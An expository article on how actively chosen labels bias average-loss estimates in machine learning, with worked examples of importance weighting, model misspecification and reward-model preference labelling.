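# Statistical bias in active learning and its correction by importance weighting

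## What does it mean to learn from labels that an algorithm has chosen?

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which examples people will label. Ordinary supervised learning starts from labelled examples, such as photographs with the name of what they show or emails marked as spam, and fits a model that predicts the label from the rest. The labels often cost far more than the examples do. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that annotating a speech recording word by word can take ten times as long as the recording lasts, and annotating its individual sounds 400 times as long. An active learner spends a limited labelling budget on the examples that seem likely to improve the model most. Examples chosen this way no longer represent the population, so the average loss over them is a biased estimate of the population's average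 loss. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which weights each example in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

Active learning runs in a loop. The learner fits a model to a small labelled set, often a random one. It then scores each unlabelled candidate with an acquisition function, which estimates how useful that candidate's label would be. An annotator labels the top candidate or a batch of high scorers, and the learner refits the model on the enlarged set. The loop repeats with scores from the new model until the labelling budget runs out. With neural networks, the learner usually selects batches. Sener and Savarese (2017) explain in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a single extra label hardly changes a large network and that every round needs a full training run.

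Settles illustrates the possible gain with 400 points from two overlapping clouds, one for each class. A simple classifier reached an accuracy of 0.7 with labels for 30 random points and 0.9 with labels for 30 points chosen by the algorithm. This is a single draw picked for illustration, and the random sample seems unlucky, since the best possible boundary between the clouds is right about 98% of the time. A second test is better evidence because it averages over ten splits of the data. The task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts in an archive of online discussions, and after 30 new labels the accuracy was 0.810 with active selection and 0.730 without it.

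Examples can reach the learner in two ways. In the stream setting, they arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to request each label. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, compare this to the secretary problem, in which a manager must accept or reject each applicant at the interview without having seen the rest. In the pool setting, the learner has a fixed set of unlabelled examples from the start and can score and rank them all before selecting any. Settles found the pool setting much more common in applied work.

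Acquisition functions are numerous, but three ideas account for much of the field.

- Uncertainty sampling selects the example whose predicted label is least certain, which with two classes means the one whose predicted probability lies nearest to one half.
- Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, selects the input on which the parameter settings that fit the data so far make confident predictions that contradict one another.
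- Coverage methods, such as the one Sener and Savarese proposed, select points so that no example in the pool lies far from a labelled one.

In their original form, these rules take the candidate or batch that scores best. A learner can also choose at random, using the scores to make high-scoring examples more likely to be selected while leaving the others some chance. The probability of selecting an example at a given step is its selection probability (some papers call it the proposal), and the corrections for bias all depend on knowing it.

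### Risk and its estimation

A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. It may be 0 for a correct class and 1 for a wrong one, or the squared distance between a predicted temperature and the actual one. Write $L(y, f(x))$ for the loss of a model $f$ on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. The population risk is the expected loss on the distribution $p$ that the model is meant for:

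$$r = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[L(y, f(x))].$$

Nobody can compute $r$ exactly, since nobody has labels for the whole population. The empirical risk puts a plain mean over $N$ labelled examples in its place:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L(y_n, f(x_n)).$$

Training is usually a search for the model that makes this mean small. The mean can stand in for $r$ when the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and none affects which others turn up. Each term of the sum then has expected value $r$, and so does the mean. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) point out in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* that the model must also not depend on the examples used to test it, a condition most authors leave implicit. A model usually does better on the examples it was fitted to than on fresh ones.

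An estimator is any rule that turns a sample into a guess at $r$, and statisticians judge it by its bias, variance and consistency. Suppose a fixed classifier gets 20% of a population of photographs wrong, so that $r = 0.20$ when each error costs 1. An investigator who doesn't know this labels 25 random photographs and uses the share of errors as the estimate. Bias is the gap between an estimator's expected value and the truth. Here it is zero, because the share averages 0.20 over many repetitions. Variance measures how widely single results scatter around their own average. Here it is $0.2 \times 0.8 / 25 = 0.0064$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.08, so a result of 0.12 or 0.28 would not be surprising. With 2,500 photographs the standard deviation falls to 0.008. This estimator is also consistent, which means that its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

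An estimator can have one of these properties without the others. The loss on the first photograph alone is an unbiased estimate of $r$, but it is not consistent, because its variance stays the same however many photographs follow. If the investigator adds one imaginary error to a sample of 25 real photographs, the expected estimate is about 0.23. This estimator is biased, but its bias shrinks toward zero as the number of real photographs grows, and it is consistent. An estimator that always returns 0.25, whatever the photographs show, has a bias of 0.05 and no variance. Its mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance, is 0.0025, compared with 0.0064 for the average over 25 photographs. An unbiased estimate may therefore be further from the truth than a biased one, at least while the sample is small.

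### Recovering one average from another distribution's samples

Now suppose that the available photographs come from some other distribution than the population. Importance sampling, a long-established technique in computational statistics, recovers the population average all the same. Let $p$ be the distribution of interest and $q$ the one that supplies the samples. For any function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[g(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,g(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[w(x)\,g(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

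The middle step multiplies and divides by $q(x)$ (for continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum). The mean of $w(x)\,g(x)$ over samples from $q$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average of $g$ under $p$. The ratio $w(x)$ is the importance weight. It reduces the influence of inputs that are more likely under $q$ than under $p$, and increases the influence of inputs that are less likely. The identity requires $q$ to be positive wherever $p$ is, because weighting cannot account for inputs that are never sampled.

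The photographs show the arithmetic. Let 80% of the population be sharp, with an error rate of 10%, and let 20% be blurred, with an error rate of 60%. The population risk is $0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20$, as before. A sample that is half sharp and half blurred has an expected plain average of 0.35. The weights are $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for a sharp photograph and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for a blurred one, and the expected weighted average is

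$$0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.20.$$

A loss depends on the label as well as the input, so using it here requires one more assumption. Kimura and Hino (2024) call this assumption covariate shift in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. The two distributions may differ in how often each input appears, but a given input must have the same distribution of labels under both. Active learning normally meets this condition because the learner selects an example before anyone knows its label.

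The identity gives the expected value of the weighted losses but does not limit their variance. In the half-and-half sample, a single weighted loss has a variance of 0.136, slightly below the 0.16 of an ordinary random draw, because the sampling favours photographs on which errors are common. If blurred photographs made up only 2% of the sample, each would have a weight of 10, and the variance would be about 1.2. Kimura and Hino describe training on the weighted loss as unbiased but numerically unstable when samples are small.

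### Reward models and the price of a comparison

In some applications, annotators label pairs. Developers who cannot write down a formula for a good answer, for example, use a reward model to score a language model's responses. Lambert (2025) describes the basic procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Each item of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and an annotator's choice between them. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, but the answer they pick may still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other.

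Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability of preference. If $s(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)} + e^{s(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Put differently, the log odds of preferring the first response equal the difference in reward. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. To fit the model, developers look for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns this into a loss for each comparison, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

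$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big).$$

This is the logistic loss. When two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69 whichever one the annotator chooses. If the first response's reward is higher by 3, the model predicts that annotators will prefer it 95% of the time. The loss is then 0.05 if the annotator prefers the first response and 3.05 if the annotator prefers the second.

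A comparison is therefore an example with a two-valued label, and everything above applies to it. A distribution over prompts and pairs of responses defines a population risk, and a set of unlabelled pairs can serve as a pool. In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues treated preference learning as classification of pairs and applied BALD to it. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) run the active learning loop on language-model responses. They score a pool of pairs with the current reward model, send the best batch to annotators, add the annotators' choices to the data and retrain.

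A single comparison is cheap to label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the development of one family of reward models, puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of $0.67 from a commercial annotation service. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items in each of two datasets, taking just under a minute an item, or about six minutes an item when they also explained their reasoning aloud.

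Labelling is expensive because there are so many possible comparisons. Generating responses costs little, but eight responses to a prompt make 28 pairs, and 10,000 such prompts make 280,000. At $0.67 each, labelling all of them would cost about $188,000. The Skywork team, with fewer than 20 annotators, produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, and at that pace the 280,000 pairs would take around two years. Developers also face this cost again with each new model, because, as Lambert explains, preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. He puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at roughly $500,000, and says that developers who want the most from human data spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

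Labels from another AI model weaken this argument considerably. In *Balancing the Budget*, each preference label from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, cost $0.0011, about one six-hundredth of the human price. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports one to two cents a pair, including the cost of generating the conversations. Where such labels are good enough, a developer can label the whole pool and has much less reason to choose which examples to label. Human judgement still seems worth using selectively, though. In the Skywork project, people worked on only a couple of per cent of the final training pool, and the team credits that work with most of the gain in performance.

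## Why is the average loss on chosen labels wrong, and in which direction?

The bias is easiest to see when the model is no longer changing. Suppose a developer wants to know a trained classifier's mean loss on a pool of $N$ examples, but can label only $M$ of them and lets an active learner choose which. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian et al., 2026) treats the model, the inputs and the true labels as fixed in this situation. Example $i$ then has a fixed loss $\ell_i$, unknown until the example is labelled, and only the learner's selection of examples is random. The target is the mean loss of the whole pool, $\bar\ell$. If the pool is a random sample of the population, $\bar\ell$ is an unbiased estimate of the population risk, so an estimator's bias relative to $\bar\ell$, averaged over possible pools, equals its bias relative to the population risk.

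Let $I_m$ be the example selected at draw $m$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the unweighted average $\tilde R$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m, \qquad \mu_m = \mathbb{E}[\ell_{I_m}].$$

Farquhar and colleagues prove this and note that the result generally differs from the population risk. Each $\mu_m$ averages over all possible outcomes of the earlier draws. A draw made uniformly at random at the start has $\mu_m = \bar\ell$, so the random set that many active learners start with reduces the bias but does not remove it.

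### The bias as a covariance

For a single draw, let $q_i$ be the selection probability of example $i$. Random sampling would give every example $1/N$. The bias of the draw is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_I] - \bar\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(q_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\ell_i = N\,\mathrm{Cov}(q, \ell),$$

where the covariance runs over the pool and counts each example equally. It is positive when the examples that the learner favours tend to have high losses, and negative when they tend to have low ones. Uneven selection alone does no harm. A learner that prefers photographs taken on Tuesdays gives an unbiased average if the model does equally well on Tuesday's photographs and on the rest. And since the losses belong to the model, the same selection can be biased for one model and unbiased for another.

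For example, suppose a pool has three easy items with a loss of 0.1 each and one hard item with a loss of 0.9, so the true mean loss is 0.3. If the learner draws the hard item first with probability 1/2 and each easy item with probability 1/6, the expected loss at the first draw is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, which is 0.2 above the true mean. This bias equals the pool size, 4, times the covariance between selection probability and loss, 0.05.

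The learner then draws a second item from the remaining three, in the same proportions. If it drew the hard item first, only easy ones are left and the loss is 0.1. If it drew an easy item first, it now draws the hard one with probability 3/5, and the expected loss is 0.58. These two cases are equally likely, so $\mu_2 = 0.34$, and the expected unweighted average is $(0.5 + 0.34)/2 = 0.42$. Counting outcomes gives the same answer. The sample includes the hard item with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, and its average loss is 0.5 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. Uniform random sampling would include the hard item only half the time, so its expected average would equal the true mean of 0.3. Suitable weights also bring the learner's expected estimate back to 0.3.

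The covariance form extends from one draw to a whole sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an identity that holds for any sample, however someone came by it. Let $R_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has a label and 0 if not, and let $f = M/N$ be the fraction of the pool with labels. Then

$$\tilde R - \bar\ell = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, \ell)}{f} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma,$$

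where $\rho$ is the correlation between having a label and the loss, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses. This is pure algebra and needs no assumption about how the selection worked. To get the bias, replace $R_i$ with the probability that example $i$ ends up in the sample. In the four-item pool that is 0.8 for the hard item and 0.4 for each easy one. The covariance is 0.06, and dividing by $f = 0.5$ gives 0.12, the difference between 0.42 and 0.3.

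A tiny correlation can cause a large error when the sample is a small part of a large population. Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election and reporting that vote in a survey. In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, the square root is close to 10 and the error is about 0.05 standard deviations. A random sample of about 400 people would be as accurate.

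### Why more labels are not enough

Continuing the four-item example to the end of the pool gives these values.

| Labels | Chance that the sample includes the hard item | Expected unweighted average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |

The bias falls because the learner uses up the hard items and has to take the easy ones as well. Another way to write the error makes this explicit:

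$$\tilde R - \bar\ell = (1-f)\,\big(\text{mean loss of labelled examples} - \text{mean loss of unlabelled examples}\big).$$

The average loss on the labelled examples is wrong whenever it differs from the average loss on the unlabelled ones. With 1% of the pool labelled, the error is 99% of that difference. Only labelling the whole pool ($f = 1$) guarantees zero error, and active learning then saves no labels.

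The bias depends on the fraction of the pool that has been labelled, so even a large number of labels may not remove it. Suppose a pool has one million hard items and three million easy ones, with the same losses as before, and each remaining hard item is always three times as likely as each remaining easy one to be chosen next. After two million labels, the expected average is still about 0.42. Chance variation has almost disappeared by then, so practically every run gives that wrong answer. A stream has no pool to exhaust, so the bias lasts as long as the learner keeps favouring hard examples.

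### Pessimistic and optimistic selection

Active learning bias is usually pessimistic, meaning that the chosen examples make the model look worse than it is. A learner cannot compute the loss on an example before it has the label, but many acquisition functions in effect predict it. *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (2020) shows that the score in uncertainty sampling is the classifier's estimate of its error on the candidate. If a two-class classifier gives its preferred class a probability of 0.55, its estimated error is 45%. At a probability of 0.99, the estimate is 1%. If these probabilities are roughly right, ranking candidates by uncertainty also ranks them by expected loss, and the covariance is positive.

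In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a review of 164 studies on wildlife recordings and images, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) call error rates from such labels "systematically pessimistic". They say the bias arises because the method is meant to oversample difficult cases, not because it is implemented badly. A detection threshold that ecologists fit to these labels will also be wrong for the full stream of recordings.

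The argument fails when the classifier is confident and wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls such cases unknown unknowns and gives the example of an image classifier that fails on white dogs. It argues that active learning cannot discover these errors because the model's confidence does not reveal them.

Suppose a pool holds 100 photographs. The classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 60 of them. Another 20 are ambiguous, and it assigns each of the two classes 0.5. The last 20 show white dogs, and it assigns the wrong class 0.99. The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class, so it is 0.01 for each photograph in the first group, 0.69 for each ambiguous one and 4.61 for each white dog. The mean loss over the pool is 1.07. If only 20 photographs can be labeled, uncertainty sampling selects exactly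 the ambiguous ones, whose mean loss is 0.69, so the bias here is optimistic.

The direction of the bias depends on the loss as well as on which photographs are chosen. If the developer counts errors instead of using the logarithmic loss, and a guess on an ambiguous photograph is right half the time, the true error rate is 30% but the estimate from the same 20 labels is 50%, which is too high. Under the logarithmic loss, the direction also depends on how common confident errors are. With 11 white dogs instead of 20, and typical photographs replacing the rest, the estimate would be slightly too high, and with 12 it would be slightly too low.

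A model is more likely to make confident errors where it has seen no data, and uncertainty sampling may be slow to select points there. In an illustration in *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning*, uncertainty sampling found one boundary between the classes and kept sampling along it. It would have sampled a region without any labels only after every other candidate. So although it seems fair to assume by default that the average overestimates the loss when the model's confidence is roughly accurate, a developer cannot count on this as a safety margin.

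### Measurements on fixed models

Farquhar and colleagues measured the bias in three settings, each time with a model whose parameters did not depend on the chosen examples.

The first model was a straight line fitted to curved data, with squared error as the loss. The pool held 101 points, five in a small outlying cluster and 96 in two larger ones. The learner was more likely to pick points far from those it had already sampled, so it picked from the outlying cluster more often than that cluster's share of the pool. Over 1,000 acquisition runs, the unweighted average loss overestimated the risk until every point in the pool was labeled.

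The second experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and a Bayesian neural network, which represents its parameters by a probability distribution rather than by single values. To make the data resemble a difficult practical case, Farquhar and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels and removed images until there were 100 images of a 0 for every image of a 9. They trained one network on 1,000 images, froze it, and then drew test images with probabilities that rose steeply with the BALD score. The unweighted average was again too high. They say the imbalance and the noise make the bias more distorting.

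The third setting used FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits. The bias there was small, and the estimates varied widely from run to run with every estimator. Choosing examples by their BALD score evidently does not always produce a large bias, as one would expect if the size of the bias depends on how closely the score tracks the loss.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, repeated the measurement on tables of numerical data, using networks whose number of layers is treated as uncertain. Over 40 repetitions, the unweighted average tended to overestimate the risk, and its bias approached zero only as the number of labels approached the size of the pool. Both groups subtract the estimate from the risk, so an overestimate appears as a negative bias in their graphs. These are all small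 problems, but the bias has the same sign across quite different models and selection rules.

Few users of active learning have paid attention to this bias. Farquhar and colleagues informally surveyed the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that applied active learning with neural networks to images and cited an influential 2017 paper on the method. Two of the 15 mentioned the bias and none corrected it. At least two presented active learning as a remedy for an unrepresentative pool, which works only if the chosen examples happen to resemble the population better than the pool does. The survey is several years old, but the neglect seems to have continued. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) still describes the bias as "ill-addressed". McEwen and colleagues recommend validating on a separate, representative set of labels, and found that the studies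 they reviewed almost never included the cost of labelling such a set.

### Two other sources of error

Wrong labels also distort the average loss, even under random sampling. Suppose a two-class model is wrong on 20% of a pool and annotators mislabel a random 10% of the examples. The wrong labels add false errors on 8% of the pool and hide real errors on 2%, so the measured error rate is 26%. Labelling the entire pool would eliminate active learning bias but leave the measured error rate at 26%. Importance weights correct only for how examples were selected, so they do not fix wrong labels either.

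In practice the two problems tend to occur together. McEwen and colleagues point out that the examples that confuse a model are often the hardest for people to label, and that annotators sometimes skip them or mark them as uncertain. The chosen set may then contain a larger share of wrong labels than the pool. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), which tests uncertainty sampling with artificial noise on three small datasets, recommends measuring the error rate in the acquired labels as well as in the pool.

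The other source of error is overfitting bias, the gap between population risk and training loss that arises because the loss is computed on the data the model was fitted to. It can occur without active selection. Suppose two items are chosen uniformly at random from the same four-item pool, and a flexible model is trained until its loss on both is zero. If its loss on each of the other two is 0.3, the mean over the pool is 0.15, while the training loss is 0. Every item had the same chance of selection, so active learning bias is zero and the whole gap is overfitting bias.

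Meng's identity also covers overfitting, where the covariance between having a label and the loss is negative. The loss on labelled examples is low because the model trained on them, whereas active learning selects examples for labelling because their loss is likely to be high. This is why the definition of active learning bias holds the model fixed. Once the model has trained on the chosen examples, the difference between training loss and test loss combines the two effects, which usually have opposite signs.

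Farquhar and colleagues measured active learning bias and overfitting bias separately. For active learning bias, they froze a model and compared the unweighted average loss on chosen test examples with the mean loss on all test examples. For overfitting bias, they trained a model on chosen examples, weighting the training losses to remove the effect of selection, and compared the weighted average with the risk on test data. The two biases had opposite signs, which they use to explain why correcting active learning bias made some neural networks worse. Murray and colleagues object that the sizes of the two biases are not directly comparable, because one comes from training data and the other from test data.

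## When does a biased loss lead training to the wrong model?

Training compares models by their average loss, so bias in that loss matters only when it changes which model has the lowest one. If selection raised every model's expected loss by 0.1, the same model would still be lowest. But the bias can differ between models, and whether this changes which model is lowest depends largely on whether the model class is misspecified, meaning that no model in it exactly describes how labels depend on inputs.

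### When the class contains the truth

Active selection changes how often each input appears but leaves the distribution of labels at any given input as it was. Call that distribution $f(y \mid x)$, let $m(y \mid x, \theta)$ be the model's version of it with parameters $\theta$, and let $q(x)$ be the distribution of the chosen inputs. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that minimise the average logarithmic loss, $-\log m(y \mid x, \theta)$. With many labels this average approaches

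$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\,H(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,m(\cdot \mid x,\theta)\big)\big].$$

The first term, the entropy $H(x)$, is the loss that randomness in the labels causes even for a perfect model, and it does not depend on $\theta$. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with $m$ instead of $f$. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the two distributions agree. If some $\theta_0$ makes them agree at every input, the second term is zero at $\theta_0$ whatever $q$ is, so no selection of inputs can give another model a lower expected loss.

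Another model may still have the same expected loss as the true model, $\theta_0$. Labels at a single input fix the height of a straight line there but not its slope, and a quadratic curve needs at least three different inputs. If the inputs are varied enough to rule out such ties, the unweighted fit converges to the truth under standard conditions. This holds even though an active learner's $q$ changes as labels come in, because $\theta_0$ minimises the expected loss at every step.

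Skewed inputs do change how many labels the learner needs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a broad set of correct models, the excess loss after $n$ labels shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how much a label at a sampled input reveals about the parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ does the same for inputs from the population. If the two distributions match, the trace is simply the number of parameters. No algorithm has a better worst-case rate, and importance weighting uses labels less efficiently. The theorem assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't strictly cover a learner that adapts, but it does show that weighting a correct model has a cost and no long-run benefit.

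### A line fitted to a parabola

If the class is misspecified, the KL divergence cannot be zero everywhere. The fit then trades errors at some inputs against errors at others, and $q$ determines how much each input counts. Shimodaira analysed this case in 2000. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) summarises the result that unweighted maximum likelihood finds the best model for the training distribution, which can be very different from the best one for the population.

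Suppose $y = x^2$, with no noise, and $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The model is a straight line and the loss is the squared error. The slope of the best line is the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The mean of $y$ is 1/3 and the mean of $x$ is 1/2, so the intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The mean squared error of this line is 1/180, or about 0.0056.

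If the learner instead samples inputs with density $2x$, it labels points near 1 often and points near 0 rarely. The covariance becomes 1/15 and the variance 1/18, so the slope is 1.2. The means of $x^2$ and $x$ are now 1/2 and 2/3, so the intercept is $0.5 - 1.2 \times 2/3 = -0.3$. This line's population error is 0.0100, 80% more than the best line's, and with more labels from the same density the fit converges to this line rather than the best one. A quadratic model avoids the problem because it contains $x^2$ and, without noise, can recover it from labels at any three different inputs.

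For the best line, the expected unweighted average loss under density $2x$ is still 0.0056, so its active learning bias is zero. The line with slope 1.2 has an expected average of only 0.0033, far below its true risk of 0.0100. Training goes wrong because selection makes a worse line's loss look too low, even though it gives an accurate loss for the best one. Checking the bias on the best line alone would not reveal this problem.

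Classical experimental design is a more extreme case. The design that estimates a linear model's coefficients most precisely places inputs at the corners of the permitted region, "for better or worse", as *Model-based Design for GPs* remarks. On the interval from 0 to 1, half the labels go at each end. The table compares the three ways of choosing inputs. Its second column applies the trace formula to the case where the true function is a line and the labels are noisy.

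| Inputs | Labels needed if the truth is a line (uniform = 1) | Line fitted to $x^2$ | Error on labelled inputs | Error on the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | $x - 1/6$ | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Density $2x$ | 1.5 | $1.2x - 0.3$ | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.67 | $x$ | 0 | 0.0333 |

Labelling only the ends saves a third of the labels if the line is correct. If the truth is the parabola, the fitted line has zero training loss but six times the minimum error. Labels in the middle would reveal the curve, but a design that assumes the line is correct gives no reason to collect them.

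### A threshold that stays in the wrong place

In the parabola example, the sampling density stays the same throughout. When a learner adapts, an early mistake can also determine which labels it requests later. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) illustrates this with points on a line and classifiers that label everything to the left of a threshold negative and everything else positive. The learner starts with the labels of a few randomly chosen points and then uses uncertainty sampling, which here means requesting the label of the point nearest the current threshold.

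The points form four groups. From left to right, they are:

- 45% of the data, all negative;
- 5%, all positive;
- 5%, negative in the left half and positive in the right half;
- 45%, all positive.

The best threshold lies between the first two groups and misclassifies only the negative half of the third group, an error of 2.5%. But a small random sample may well come entirely from the two large groups, and the first fitted threshold then falls between them, inside the third group. The unlabelled point nearest the threshold is also in the third group, and so is every later point queried. The threshold settles at the middle of that group, where it misclassifies the whole second group, an error of 5%, and even infinitely many labels would not move it. A starting set of ten random labels misses the second group 60% of the time.

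The learner's threshold makes almost no errors on the labels it has, whereas the best threshold gets every negative label in the third group wrong. This failure depends on misspecification, meaning that no single threshold can fit all four groups. If the second group were negative, as the learner assumes, the same queries would lead quickly to the best threshold. Importance weights could not help this learner, because it has zero probability of selecting a point from the second group.

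Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes one way to avoid this problem. The algorithm keeps every threshold that is still plausible given the data and requests a label whenever these thresholds disagree about a point. After a first sample from the two large groups, all the thresholds between those groups remain plausible. They disagree about the second group, so the algorithm requests labels there. Where they all agree, it uses the agreed label instead of requesting one. Some of these inferred labels will be wrong, but each wrong label changes the measured error of every remaining threshold by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

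This safety doesn't remove the advantage of active learning, but imperfect models limit it. When a threshold can separate the classes perfectly, Dasgupta notes, a binary search may need about 20 labels where random sampling needs a million. If the best classifier instead has an error rate of $\nu$, and the learner must get within a much smaller margin $\varepsilon$ of that rate, any active learner needs on the order of $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, compared with $\nu/\varepsilon^2$ for random sampling. With $\nu$ at 2.5%, the saving is a factor of about 40, ignoring constants, however small $\varepsilon$ becomes.

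### The argument from the likelihood principle

There is a Bayesian argument that selection never needs correcting. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, proposed criteria for choosing the most informative measurements. He was aware that such choices skew the data but, as Farquhar and colleagues recount, dismissed the concern by appeal to the likelihood principle. According to this principle, everything the data can reveal about a model's parameters is in the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of those parameters. For actively chosen data, the likelihood is

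$$P(\text{data} \mid \theta) = \prod_{t} s(x_t \mid \text{earlier data})\; m(y_t \mid x_t, \theta),$$

where $s$ is the learner's rule for selecting the next input. The rule uses only inputs and earlier labels, so $s$ does not contain $\theta$. It therefore cancels when Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior, the distribution of belief over parameters after seeing the data. The posterior is the same as if somebody had fixed all the inputs in advance, and a weight on any example would distort it.

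The algebra is correct, and for the quadratic model so is the conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the likelihood principle is controversial and that this use of it assumes a well-specified model. The second point seems decisive, because a posterior can assign probability only to parameters in the model class. A Bayesian who considers only straight lines and samples with density $2x$ will become ever more certain of slope 1.2 and intercept −0.3, the line that best explains the collected labels. The developer wants the line that predicts best across the population, and nothing in the posterior indicates that the two lines differ. MacKay acknowledges in his abstract that all his criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness".

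### How much misspecification does it take?

Hardly any model is exactly right, so in practice it matters how the damage grows with the size of the model's error. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) studies this by simulation, using a learner that always picks the input expected to give the most information about the parameters. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, the truth was a randomly drawn quadratic curve plus noise, and the learner requested 100 labels at inputs between 0 and 100. When the model was quadratic or cubic, active selection lowered the risk faster than random sampling, and both reached the lowest achievable risk. When the model was a straight line, active selection ended with a higher risk than random sampling.

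Sloman and colleagues measured misspecification as the average KL divergence, over the population, between the truth and the best model in the class. They measured harm as the proportion by which the trained model's risk exceeds that best model's risk. They call this active learning bias, although it describes the result of training, not the average loss of a fixed model. Harm increased with misspecification, including when they fitted quadratic curves and the true function was cubic.

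In linear regression with a fixed noise level, the most informative next input depends on the earlier inputs and not on their labels. The learner could therefore plan the whole sequence before seeing any labels, and the plan would be the same whatever the true function was. This rules out the explanation they had expected here, that a misspecified model does damage by choosing worse inputs. Misspecification instead magnifies the effect of a given skew. In the parabola example, doubling the curvature to $y = 2x^2$ leaves the selection unchanged but quadruples the excess error.

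Assuming more noise appeared to remove the problem. The simulated noise had a standard deviation of 100, but when the misspecified models assumed 1,000, active and random selection ended at almost the same risk. Sloman and colleagues then gave the models that assumed more noise the inputs from the original runs. The improvement was nearly identical, so it did not come from choosing different inputs. They attribute it to the wider spread of the models' predictions, which overlap more with the truth, and report that the largest misspecification fell from 4.44 to 1.85.

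Much of this improvement seems to come from measuring risk by KL divergence. For normal distributions, the KL divergence divides the squared gap between the two means by twice the assumed variance, so a tenfold increase in the assumed standard deviation makes the same error in the curve count for a hundredth as much, reducing 4.44 to 0.04. The other 1.81 is the penalty for overstating the noise, which even a model with a perfect curve would incur. The assumed noise also doesn't change the fitted line, since maximum likelihood gives the least-squares line for normal noise of any fixed size. In the parabola example, a learner that assumed ten times the noise would still arrive at slope 1.2 and an error of 0.0100. It would be less overconfident, which has some value, but its predictions would be no closer.

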